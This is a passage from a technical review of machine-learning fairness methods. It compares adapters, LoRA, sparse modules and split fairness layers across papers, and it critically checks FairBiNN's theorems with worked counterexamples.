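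Modules with more weights had a higher AUC on all eight conditions. For pneumonia, it rose from 0.791 to 0.812 and then to 0.855. The gaps between patient groups followed no consistent pattern. Attention pooling, for example, narrowed the racial gap for lung lesions but widened it for pneumonia. The linear heads, which have the fewest weights, produced the most extreme gaps.

Attention pooling also receives more information than the other two modules, so the modules differ in more than their number of weights. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the module's size fixed and changed which four layers it took input from. The gaps still varied, and for consolidation they varied even though overall AUC hardly changed. The information the trainable part receives seems to matter at least as much as its size.

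*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports a similar check on four language models. The researchers trained 84 extra versions, varying settings such as the rank of LoRA's correction, which determines how many weights it adds. Of 15 statistical tests covering safety and fairness, two found that the number of trained weights had an effect, which is not far from what chance would produce. No two settings differed significantly in either case. With only four base models, the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, one method, which learns artificial words to place in the prompt, lost accuracy on fairness questions as the prompt grew longer.

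Training more weights can improve fairness when balanced data are available. On balanced generated faces, Zhao and colleagues got narrower gaps when they trained most of the network than when they trained one block. A network that is already biased has to change to become fair, and training too few weights can prevent that. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares four ResNets, from 18 to 101 layers, on seven datasets and finds that total network size has no consistent effect on fairness either.

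### Keeping a model fair in a new population

The bound from Laakom and colleagues assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data. A bank that moves a credit model from one state to another cannot rely on that assumption. Baharlouei and Ahmadi (2025), in *Sparse Parameter Adaptation for Fair Model Transfer Across Domains*, study this case when the original training data are unavailable and data from the new population are limited, with few or no labels.

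Their method doesn't choose the free weights in advance. For a linear model, it adds a penalty on the total distance that the weights move from their old values:

$$\mu\sum_i\left|\theta_i-\theta_i^0\right|$$

The penalty $\mu$ applies to even the smallest change in a weight, so most weights stay fixed, and a weight changes only if the benefit exceeds $\mu$. A constraint limits the covariance between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. Computing this covariance requires predictions and group memberships but no labels, so the method can work in a population where nobody has recorded outcomes. For deep networks, the penalty applies to whole groups of weights, so each group either changes or stays fixed.

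Covariance detects only linear relationships, so Baharlouei and Ahmadi also explore a measure based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which detects other kinds of dependence. On New Adult, a US census dataset, they tested models in states other than the ones they were trained on and report better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. In their basic form, both the covariance constraint and the $\chi^2$ measure concern demographic parity, so they can reduce accuracy where the groups' true rates differ, even when few weights are trained.

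## The case for adding small trainable modules to a frozen model

The methods so far overwrite some of a model's original weights or replace its head. Another approach leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains a small added module that alters the numbers passing through the model. Its main advantage is that removing the module restores the original model exactly. An organisation can also keep one large model with a module for each sensitive attribute, and switch on only the modules it needs.

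Even with the original weights frozen, a small module can change any of the model's outputs while it is switched on. Researchers therefore still have to measure its effect on utility.

### How the modules work

*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) compared three kinds of module in BERT and GPT-2 small. Both models have twelve layers and represent each word with 768 numbers.

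An adapter is a small network inserted into a layer. Let $H$ be the layer's output, a table with one row of 768 numbers for each word. The adapter computes a correction and adds it:

$$H\leftarrow H+f(HW_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks each row from 768 numbers to 16, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the row back to 768. The two matrices have $2\times768\times16=24{,}576$ weights, and their additive offsets bring the total to 25,360, compared with about 7.1 million in one full layer of BERT. Twelve adapters have 304,320 weights, less than 0.3% of either model.

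Prefix tuning changes the attention step. For each word, an attention head compares a query with the keys of the other words and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Prefix tuning puts trainable keys $P_K$ and values $P_V$ in front of the real ones:

$$\text{Attn}\left(Q,\,[P_K;K],\,[P_V;V]\right)$$

This works as if every text began with a few artificial words whose content is trained separately in each layer. Sixteen such words take 24,576 weights per layer, or 294,912 in all. Prompt tuning adds artificial words only at the input, so the frozen layers process them like any other words. Sixteen of these take 12,288 weights for the whole model.

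LoRA adds a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With rank 4, $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, so together they have 6,144. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

### Gender bias in BERT and GPT-2

Xie and Lukasiewicz balanced the training text by swapping gendered words, so that a Wikipedia sentence such as "He is a doctor" also appeared as "She is a doctor". They then trained each module to predict words in this text, without a fairness penalty. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned all the model's weights on the same text with the same objective.

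The table also includes two methods that need no such training. SentenceDebias finds and removes directions in the representation that separate masculine from feminine sentences. SelfDebias gives the model a description of the bias and lowers the probability of words that the description makes more likely. Each cell gives the stereotype scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where 50 is ideal, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

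| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 / 60.3 / 5.2 | 56.9 / 62.7 / 29.7 |
| All weights | 56.1 / 56.4 / 5.5 | 55.9 / 61.9 / 81.8 |
| Adapters | 51.7 / 56.0 / 4.9 | 52.3 / 60.3 / 35.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.6 / 57.8 / 4.4 | 54.7 / 61.4 / 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.6 / 58.1 / 4.6 | 54.1 / 61.3 / 30.6 |
| SentenceDebias | 52.3 / 59.4 / 5.2 | 56.1 / 56.1 / 56.9 |
| SelfDebias | 52.3 / 59.3 / 7.1 | 56.1 / 60.8 / 31.5 |

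Adapters gave lower stereotype scores than full fine-tuning in all four comparisons and raised GPT-2's perplexity much less. The language score on StereoSet hardly changed; GPT-2's fell from 91.0 to 90.9 with adapters and to 90.2 with full fine-tuning.

The perplexity of 81.8 is strange, because the training and test text both come from Wikipedia. When Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned all of GPT-2 on text balanced for race or religion, perplexity rose only from 33 to between 42 and 46. The training settings may therefore have caused some of the damage in the gender experiment.

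Adapters did not protect factual knowledge any better than full fine-tuning. The researchers tested BERT with fill-in-the-blank questions from four collections and measured how often the right answer was among its ten best guesses. On one collection, this share fell from 28.7% to 22.0% with adapters and to 21.4% with full fine-tuning. On the other three, the adapter version did worse than the fully fine-tuned one. These figures come from single runs.

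Training the modules also saved less time and memory than you would expect from their size, because it still requires running the whole frozen model and passing gradients back through it. Fine-tuning all of BERT took about six hours and 19 GB of memory, while training a module took four to five hours and 12 to 17 GB.

The method worked less well for race and religion. Xie and Lukasiewicz had to use much larger modules, with adapters of up to about 7 million weights, and in three of eight tests no module reduced the stereotype score by a statistically significant amount. On religion, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 62.9 to 68.0 with adapters and to 83.1 with prompt tuning, while SelfDebias lowered it to 56.2. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the swapped text was the cause, because their word lists for race and religion were shorter and contained more ambiguous words. If the data is at fault,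 full fine-tuning should have the same problem, and it did for BERT, whose score rose to 65.3.

### How much a stereotype score can show

These scores are weak evidence that a model will treat people fairly in use. A model that chose words at random would get a perfect 50. The gender part of CrowS-Pairs has only 262 pairs of sentences, so BERT's fall from 57.3 to 51.7 with adapters means that its preference changed on a net 15 pairs. The significance tests account for variation between training runs, but a different set of 262 pairs could give a different result.

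Whether fine-tuning appears to reduce stereotyping also depends on the benchmark. After full fine-tuning on text balanced for religion, GPT-2's stereotype score fell from 62.9 to 54.9 on CrowS-Pairs but rose from 63.3 to 64.4 on StereoSet.

Xie and Lukasiewicz acknowledge the more basic problem that both benchmarks measure stereotyping, not whether a model gives one group fewer jobs or loans. American crowd workers wrote the benchmarks' sentences, and Blodgett and others have documented flaws in how the benchmarks define and measure bias. The same objection applies to the GPT-2 results of Gira and colleagues and of Chintam and colleagues.

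A test closer to real use compares a model's errors on a task. Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned the original models to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about, for example, a physician and a secretary. After full fine-tuning, BERT's F1 score on the harder sentences was 2.9 points higher when the answer matched the stereotype than when it didn't. With adapters, the gap was 0.5 points, but the average score was 66.3 instead of 69.5. For GPT-2, the gap was below one point with either method. Adapters therefore improved fairness on this task in one of the two models, with some loss of utility.

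### Modules that hide an attribute

*Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2022) tested modules on classification tasks. Each module is a list of changes $\delta$ to the model's weights $\theta$, almost all of them zero. Switching the module on adds $\delta$ to $\theta$, and switching it off subtracts $\delta$.

Each change is the product of a size and a mask value, $\delta=m\odot w$, and training minimises three terms:

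$$L_{\text{task}}+L_{\text{hide}}+L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first keeps the model good at its task. The second trains the representation so that an adversary cannot predict the sensitive attribute from it. The third penalises the number of nonzero changes, which the researchers capped at 1% of BERT's weights.

They measured leakage by freezing the finished model and training a new network to predict the attribute from its representation. The score is the network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group, so chance is 50% when there are two groups. In the first section, $\Delta^*$ was the largest difference in "yes" rates that any function of the representation could produce. A network with balanced accuracy $b$ produces a difference of $2b-1$, so $\Delta^*$ is at least that large.

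One task was to predict a person's occupation from a biography without names or pronouns, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Another was to recognise hateful tweets, with the writer's dialect as the sensitive attribute. A statistical model labelled each dialect as African American or White American. The table gives task accuracy, then leakage, both in per cent, for models trained with the adversarial objective.

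| What was trained | Biographies | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, nothing hidden | 84.1 / 67.2 | 82.0 / 93.0 |
| All weights, attribute hidden | 84.2 / 56.9 | 81.9 / 84.5 |
| Adapters, attribute hidden | 84.6 / 60.8 | 80.5 / 65.6 |
| Sparse module added to a finished model | 84.5 / 61.6 | 81.3 / 66.0 |
| Sparse module trained alongside the model | 84.2 / 53.7 | 81.2 / 75.4 |

Only the fourth row tests adding a sparse module to a model that already does the task. On the biographies, the module leaked more than full fine-tuning with the same objective. Its leakage of 61.6% means $\Delta^*$ is at least 0.23, compared with at least 0.14 for full fine-tuning. On the tweets, the module leaked far less than full fine-tuning. Leakage there varied by about four points between runs for several methods, which Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute to the small dataset.

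The nearly perfect 53.7% in the last row may understate how much the representation reveals about a person's sex. Some occupations, such as nursing, have far more women than men, so a correct prediction of someone's occupation also reveals something about their sex. A representation that supports 84% accuracy on occupation should contain at least that much information, which the new network may have failed to detect.

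The researchers also tested whether modules can be combined. For the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, they trained one module to hide the writer's sex and another to hide the writer's age. Adding both to a finished model reduced leakage about as much as adding each alone, to 58% for sex and to 32% for age, where chance is 20%. Task accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.3%. When they trained the modules alongside the model, combining them did not reduce accuracy. The test covered only two attributes in one dataset, so it gives little evidence about combining more.

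Often only a tiny share of the weights had to change. Hiding sex on this dataset took 0.01% of the weights, while hiding age used the full 1%. On the biographies, the changes for sex were mostly in the early layers, while those for age and dialect were mostly in the late ones. This fits the earlier finding that the location of bias depends on the attribute and the data.

### A guarantee for graph models

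Even if a leakage test does not find the attribute, a stronger network might. *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead offers a fairness guarantee for models that make predictions about people from their own data and their connections to others. Its method, GraphPAR, freezes a trained encoder and puts an adapter between the encoder and the classifier.

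The method first estimates a direction for the sensitive attribute by subtracting the average representation of one group from that of the other. Call this direction $\alpha$. Moving a person's representation $h$ to $h+t\alpha$ should make the person look more like one group or the other. The stricter of two training methods searches for the shift that changes the output of the adapter $g$ most, and reduces that change:

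$$\max_{|t|\le\epsilon}\left\lVert g(h)-g(h+t\alpha)\right\rVert$$

The guarantee comes from two calculations that add random noise to the inputs. The first gives $d_1$, the furthest the adapter's output can move for any shift in the allowed range. The second gives $d_2$, a distance the output can move without changing the classifier's answer. If $d_1<d_2$, no shift in the range changes the prediction for that person. Because both calculations rely on random samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

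With the stricter training, the guarantee held for 78% to 96% of people across three encoders and three datasets, compared with at most 28% without any debiasing. One dataset comes from the social network Pokec, where the task is to predict a user's field of work and the sensitive attribute is region. With one encoder, the adapter cut the demographic parity gap from 4.7 to 1.6 points and the difference in true-positive rates from 3.0 to 0.5, while accuracy went from 67.9% to 68.3%. FairGNN, which trains the encoder itself against an adversary, had gaps of 1.9 and 1.0 and an accuracy of 67.5%.

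The guarantee is much narrower than "provable fairness" suggests, because it applies only to noise-averaged versions of the adapter and classifier, and only to shifts along one estimated direction. If the encoder also stores region in some other way, the guarantee does not cover that. It also applies to each person separately, so a model could make a stable prediction for every individual and still predict "yes" far more often in one region. On a second Pokec dataset, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the predictions for 78% of people with their stricter training method and only 0.5% with their looser one, yet the looser method had a slightly smaller demographic parity gap (1.2 points against 1.7).

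### Switching the correction on for some people

The modules described so far apply to every input. In FairNet, which Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, introduced, a small detector reads an intermediate layer and estimates whether the person belongs to the minority group. The LoRA correction is active only if the estimate $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$W=W_0+\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\tau]\,BA$$

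The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Because the weights now depend on the input, the correction cannot be merged permanently into $W_0$.

The correction has its own objective. Let $z$ be the representation of a minority example, $z_+$ the average representation of majority examples with the same label, and $z_-$ the average for a different label. Training minimises

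$$\max\left(0,\;D(z,z_+)-D(z,z_-)+\text{margin}\right)$$

where $D$ is distance. This pulls a blond man, for example, towards other men and away from women.

Zhou and colleagues derive a condition under which the correction does not reduce overall accuracy. Suppose that applying it to everyone would raise the minority's accuracy by $g$ and lower the majority's by $c$, and that the minority's share of the population is $p$. The detector correctly flags a fraction TPR of the minority and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the majority. The change in overall accuracy is then

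$$p\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot g-(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}\cdot c$$

and it is not negative when

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\ge\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c}{g}$$

The detector has to be better when the group is smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on CelebA by varying the threshold. Their model predicts sex, with hair colour as the sensitive attribute, which is the reverse of the usual task.

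| Threshold | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always on) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 94.1% | 87.1% |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 18.7% | 5.3 | 95.4% | 86.9% |
| 0.4 | 96.7% | 6.34% | 15.3 | 95.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 3.45% | 27.2 | 95.9% | 86.2% |
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 1.48% | 42.5 | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| 1 (always off) | 0% | 0% | – | 95.8% | 77.9% |

Suppose the worst group is blond men, who make up 0.9% of the test set, or 90 of every 10,000 photographs. Applying the correction to everyone raises their accuracy by 9.2 points, or about 8 more correct answers. Overall accuracy falls by 1.7 points, or 170 answers, so other people must lose about 178 correct answers. The required ratio of losses to gains is 178 divided by 8.3, or between 21 and 22. At a threshold of 0.4, the model gains 8 correct answers and loses 11, while at 0.5 it gains 8 and loses 6.

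The measured accuracy fits this calculation, since it is below the original 95.8% at a ratio of 15.3 and above it at 27.2, but the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are within the usual variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues formally define the groups by hair colour alone. By that definition, the minority would be 13% of the test set and the required ratio only 2.4, but accuracy was still below the original at ratios of 5.3 and 15.3. Their claim that a moderately good detector is enough therefore looks too optimistic for very small groups. The formula also assumes that the people flagged by the detector are typical of their group, although a detector probably makes its mistakes on unusual ones.

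FairNet did well against methods that apply to everyone. With group labels for only part of the training data, it had an accuracy of 95.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%. Group DRO, which needs all the labels, had 94.0% and 87.4%, and last-layer retraining on balanced data had 94.3% and 86.0%. Without its detector, FairNet's accuracy was 94.1%, so most of its advantage in accuracy comes from the detector. With only 163 group labels for training, worst-group accuracy still rose from 77.7% to 81.9%.

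The best version, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, uses each person's true group at prediction time, while the other versions estimate it. An organisation that is not allowed to collect or infer sensitive attributes could not use any of them.

Zhou and colleagues also added modules one after the other, on a dataset of hateful posts. In BERT, a module for race cut the average of the two equalised odds differences from 20.1 to 11.2 points, and a second module, for gender, cut the same average for gender from 12.6 to 8.2. In DistilBERT, a smaller model, the second module cut this average for gender from 11.2 to 7.4, but the demographic parity gap for gender rose from 7.6 to 12.9.

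### Training a fair module without sharing group labels

A developer may have no access to sensitive attributes at all. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, consider a developer who holds images with task labels and a compliance officer who holds other images with sex labels. The two parties exchange only LoRA modules for a shared frozen model, an 86.6-million-weight ViT-Base trained on ImageNet. The researchers tried three ways of using the officer's module:

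- In unlearning, the officer trains a module to recognise sex, and the developer subtracts it from the model before training a module for the task.
- In adversarial training, the officer's module learns to make sex harder to predict, and the two parties take turns updating their modules.
- With an orthogonality loss, the officer trains a module to recognise sex, and the developer pays a penalty when the task module's matrices overlap with it. Only the task module remains in the final model.

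The table compares them with plain LoRA on two tasks, predicting whether someone is over 40 in UTKFace and whether someone is bald in CelebA. Each cell gives accuracy, then the differences between men and women in true-positive rate, false-positive rate and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

| Method | Over 40 | Bald |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.897 / 0.070 / 0.087 / 0.011 | 0.983 / 0.433 / 0.038 / 0.293 |
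| Unlearning | 0.891 / 0.086 / 0.082 / 0.015 | 0.983 / 0.429 / 0.038 / 0.349 |
| Adversarial | 0.872 / 0.057 / 0.064 / 0.060 | 0.950 / 0.025 / 0.083 / 0.341 |
| Orthogonality | 0.899 / 0.076 / 0.088 / 0.013 | 0.986 / 0.017 / 0.035 / 0.194 |

For baldness, the orthogonality loss almost removed a very large gap in true-positive rates and slightly improved accuracy. But very few women in CelebA are bald, and the paper's demographic parity figures imply that plain LoRA predicted "bald" for fewer than ten of the roughly 18,000 women in the test set. This gap therefore depends on a few photographs, and with plain LoRA it varied by 0.18 across three runs.

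Age prediction is the better test because the data include many men and many women over 40. On that task, the orthogonality loss widened all three gaps slightly, though by no more than the variation between runs. Adversarial training narrowed both error-rate gaps, but it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and widened the precision gap. On baldness prediction, it cut precision from 0.575 to 0.304, so most of the people it labelled bald were not. Unlearning did not consistently help on either task.

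Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality loss consistently reduces bias, but these numbers do not support so strong a claim. They compare only with plain LoRA, so the experiments do not show how full fine-tuning would compare. This report later considers whether plain LoRA is itself less fair. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Representation Fine-Tuning*, a related paper from ICML 2026, adds a fourth method based on maximising entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It reports that this method and orthogonality beat standard fine-tuning in overall utility and fairness, but that the fairness methods did worse on some measures, including the ratio of false-positive rates between groups.

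### Writing medical reports

Fairness is harder to measure when a model writes text, because many wordings can be correct. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tests LoRA modules on models that describe chest X-rays. It freezes a 7-billion-weight language model and an image encoder, and trains the modules together with the projector, a small part that passes image information to the language model. Restoring the original behaviour therefore requires removing the modules and putting back the old projector.

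A small classifier $\phi$ learns to predict a patient's age group, race and sex from the language model's middle layer. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state of patient $i$ and $a_i$ for the group. The fairness penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\log\phi(a_i\mid h_i)-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_j)$$

This quantity is large when the classifier assigns a much higher probability to a patient's group given that patient's own hidden state than given someone else's. Training the LoRA modules to reduce it removes information about the group from the hidden state.

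The table compares the method with LLaVA-Rad, the strongest existing model for this task, on reports from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a US hospital. RadGraph-F1 compares the findings in the generated report with those in the radiologist's report, GREEN uses a language model to count clinically important errors, and BLEU-4 counts shared four-word sequences. Higher scores are better on all three metrics. Each cell gives the overall score, then the gaps between the best and worst group for race, age and sex.

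| Measure | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | 29.8 / 6.2 / 20.0 / 2.2 | 28.5 / 3.5 / 5.6 / 0.5 |
| GREEN | 35.8 / 8.0 / 16.9 / 2.3 | 34.3 / 10.0 / 12.3 / 1.8 |
| BLEU-4 | 15.4 / 6.2 / 3.4 / 0.2 | 13.9 / 0.6 / 1.0 / 0.5 |

FairLLaVA narrowed seven of the nine gaps, most of all the age gap in RadGraph-F1. But overall quality fell on every measure, and the racial gap in GREEN widened from 8.0 to 10.0. That gap matters more than the gaps in BLEU-4 because GREEN measures errors that could affect treatment.

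The paper's main results obscure some of this because they combine quality and fairness into one number, the overall score divided by one plus the gap. Which model ranks higher can depend on the units. For race and RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA leads LLaVA-Rad by 6.3 to 4.1 when scores are in percentage points, but LLaVA-Rad leads by 0.281 to 0.276 when they are fractions. The researchers warn that the combined score varies widely when they resample the test patients, since it depends on the best and worst groups, which can be small.

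They also tried an adversarial version on the same language model and image encoder, using a classifier trained beforehand. Its overall GREEN score was 9.4, about a quarter of the other methods' scores, which they attribute to the model forgetting clinical knowledge. On PadChest, a dataset of X-rays with Spanish reports translated into English, FairLLaVA scored slightly higher overall than LLaVA-Rad on every measure. But the gap in GREEN score between age groups narrowed only from 31.5 to 30.5 points, with an overall score of 40.

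## The case for giving fairness its own layers during training

Most of the modules in the last section were added to a model that had already learned its task. *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2024) instead builds separate fairness layers into the network from the start. No weights are frozen, but the fairness layers train only on the fairness objective, and all the other layers train only on the prediction loss.

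The argument for giving fairness its own layers is that the main layers learn the task better when no fairness penalty interferes, and that the result should be at least as good as minimising a weighted sum of the task and fairness losses. Experiments give the method some support, but errors in the proofs invalidate the main theoretical claims.

### How FairBiNN trains two sets of weights

Let $\theta_a$ be the weights of the accuracy layers and $\theta_f$ those of the fairness layers. For the Adult census data, the network has two ordinary layers, then one fairness layer, then an output layer. Every prediction passes through all of them. Training alternates between two updates, each on its own small batch of data:

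$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a-\eta_a\nabla_{\theta_a}L_{\text{task}}(\theta_a,\theta_f)$$

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta_f\nabla_{\theta_f}L_{\text{fair}}(\theta_a,\theta_f)$$

The step sizes are $\eta_a$ and $\eta_f$, and $L_{\text{fair}}$ is the demographic parity gap computed on probabilities.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues present this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes its best reply. Accuracy leads and fairness follows:

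$$\min_{\theta_a}L_{\text{task}}\left(\theta_a,\theta_f^*(\theta_a)\right)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\theta_f^*(\theta_a)=\arg\min_{\theta_f}L_{\text{fair}}(\theta_a,\theta_f)$$

The alternating updates do not solve this problem. When the accuracy weights change, the best reply changes too, so the leader's full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_{\theta_a}L_{\text{task}}+\left(\frac{\partial\theta_f^*}{\partial\theta_a}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_f}L_{\text{task}}$$

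The listed algorithm uses only the first term. Elsewhere, the researchers describe taking several fairness steps and passing gradients back through them, which would approximate the second term, but neither the algorithm nor the proofs include this procedure.

The second term vanishes if both sets of weights minimise the same loss, because once the follower has minimised it, the loss's gradient with respect to the follower's weights is zero. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) uses this fact in MOSEL, a later method that also splits a network into a leader and a follower but trains both on one weighted loss. FairBiNN's two losses differ, so the term generally remains.

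Leaving out the follower's response changes the kind of solution that training moves toward. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) explains that plain gradient steps by two players target a Nash equilibrium, where each player does its best given the other's current choice. A Stackelberg leader also accounts for how the follower will respond.

### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the difference. Suppose the task loss is $(a+b-1)^2$ and the fairness loss is $(a+b)^2$, so the task needs the weights to add up to 1 and fairness needs them to add up to 0. Train $a$ on the task loss with step size $r_a$, and $b$ on the fairness loss with step size $r_b$. If the steps are small, each round changes the sum by about

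$$-2r_a(a+b-1)-2r_b(a+b)$$

The sum stops changing when

$$a+b=\frac{r_a}{r_a+r_b}$$

With $r_a=0.01$ and $r_b=0.03$, the sum $a+b$ settles near 0.25. Minimising the weighted objective $(a+b-1)^2+\lambda(a+b)^2$ with $\lambda=r_b/r_a=3$ also gives a sum of $1/(1+\lambda)=0.25$, so the two methods reach the same trade-off between the losses.

Under the weighted objective, both weights stop moving at the minimum, but under split training, the task updates keep raising $a$ by about 0.015 per round and the fairness updates keep lowering $b$ by the same amount. If both start at zero, $a$ is near 15 and $b$ is near −15 after 1,000 rounds, and they keep moving apart without limit. Layers in a real network combine in more complicated ways, and early stopping or a penalty on large weights could contain such a drift.

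In this example, the step sizes alone set the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so lowering one of them partway through training shifts it. The minimum of a weighted objective, by contrast, doesn't depend on the step size.

In an exact solution of the leader-follower problem, the best reply to any $a$ is $b=-a$, which makes the sum 0, the fairness loss 0 and the task loss 1. The leader's two gradient terms then cancel, so $a$ does not change. The algorithm reaches the compromise at 0.25 only because it does not solve the stated problem.

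A real fairness layer trained for demographic parity can also reach a gap of zero, because setting all its weights to zero gives everyone the same prediction. A follower that fully minimised its loss would therefore always close the gap on the training data. This means the leader-follower problem as written allows only exact parity in training, whereas the experiments produce a range of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

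### Checking the theorems

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues support the method with a chain of theorems. In Theorem 3.6, they state that if a change of weights does not raise the fairness loss, it does not raise the task loss either. If this were true, improving fairness would never reduce accuracy. But in the two-weight example, moving the sum from 1 to 0.9 lowers the fairness loss from 1 to 0.81 and raises the task loss from 0 to 0.01.

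The proof starts with a sound step. Write $\hat\theta$ for the new weights, $\epsilon$ for the largest change in the fairness weights, and $K$ for a limit on how fast the task loss can change as those weights move. Then

$$L_{\text{task}}(\hat\theta_a,\hat\theta_f)\le L_{\text{task}}(\hat\theta_a,\theta_f)+K\epsilon$$

Next, the researchers assume that the new accuracy weights are closer to their optimum than the old ones. That assumption supplies the progress they need to prove, and a lower fairness loss does not imply it. Even with the assumption, the result is only

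$$L_{\text{task}}(\hat\theta_a,\hat\theta_f)\le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_a,\theta_f)+K\epsilon$$

They then drop $K\epsilon$ because it is small, but small rises in the task loss can add up over thousands of steps. The bound of $K\epsilon$ on the rise in task loss applies only to a single small change in the fairness weights.

Theorem 3.7 states that a single small gradient step takes the fairness weights to the unique minimum of the fairness loss. The proof correctly shows that a small enough step lowers the loss, but then wrongly treats the lower value as the minimum. In the example, one step of $b$ with $r_b=0.03$ moves the sum from 1 to 0.94 and the fairness loss from 1 to 0.88, while the minimum is 0. As in ordinary gradient descent, a small enough step on the full data with the accuracy weights fixed does lower the fairness loss, unless its gradient is already zero. FairBiNN computes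 each step on a small random batch, so an individual step may not lower the loss on the full data.

Theorem 3.8 combines these two results and states that the leader-follower solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights improve one loss without worsening the other. A second pair of losses is a counterexample. Let the task loss be $a^2+(b-1)^2$ and the fairness loss be $b^2+(a-1)^2$. Training $a$ on the first and $b$ on the second sets both weights to 0, which makes both losses 1. Setting both weights to ½ lowers both losses to ½. The best value of each weight does not depend on the other, so the exact leader-follower solution also sets both weights to 0 and is not Pareto optimal.

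This problem arises generally because, where the alternating updates converge, the task loss is flat in the accuracy weights and the fairness loss is flat in the fairness weights. A small change to the fairness weights can then lower the task loss with almost no effect on the fairness loss, and a small change to the accuracy weights can lower the fairness loss with almost no effect on the task loss. Making both changes lowers both losses, unless one of them is already flat in every weight. Split training can still reach a Pareto-optimal trade-off, as it does in the first example with a sum of 0.25, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

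The comparison with the weighted objective comes in Theorem 3.9. Let $B$ be FairBiNN's solution and $W$ the weights that minimise $J=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{fair}}$. The proof runs

$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{task}}(B)&=J(B)-\lambda L_{\text{fair}}(B)\\&\le J(B)-\lambda L_{\text{fair}}(W)\\&\le J(W)-\lambda L_{\text{fair}}(W)=L_{\text{task}}(W)\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality requires $W$ to be at least as fair as $B$. The researchers justify it by saying that $W$ minimises the fairness loss, but $W$ minimises the weighted sum. The second inequality (step 16) requires $J(B)\le J(W)$. But $W$ minimises $J$, so the reverse is true, $J(W)\le J(B)$, and the argument fails. In the second pair of losses above, minimising the weighted objective with $\lambda=1$ gives a task loss of ½, half that of split training.

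Putting the inequality the right way round gives a useful result:

$$\lambda\left[L_{\text{fair}}(B)-L_{\text{fair}}(W)\right]\ge L_{\text{task}}(W)-L_{\text{task}}(B)$$

If FairBiNN has a lower task loss than a model that minimises the weighted objective, it must have a higher fairness loss. As with the nested minimum in the first section, this holds only on the training data and only if the weighted objective reaches its minimum. An advantage on both measures would have to come from easier optimisation or better performance on new data, and experiments are needed to test for either.

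Softmax, the function that usually turns scores for several classes into probabilities, has a bounded rate of change, so it does not prevent the method from being used with more than two classes. The researchers exclude softmax and list this as a limitation because they believe there is no limit to how fast its output can change as its input changes.

### Results on census and health data

The main experiments use the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and the Heritage Health dataset, which covers about 51,000 patients. The Heritage Health task is to predict an index of ten-year mortality risk, with age in nine groups as the sensitive attribute. As Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues raised $\eta$, which controls the emphasis on fairness, the parity gap narrowed and accuracy fell, which contradicts their Theorem 3.6.

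On Adult, $\eta=1000$ gave an accuracy of 82.9% and a demographic parity gap of 0.012. Predicting the lower income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time with no gap, so the model kept much of its usefulness while almost equalising the groups' rates of positive predictions. On Health, $\eta=700$ gave an accuracy of 80.2% and a gap of 0.23. Health has nine age groups and the gap is the largest difference between any two, so one group still received positive predictions 23 percentage points more often than another.

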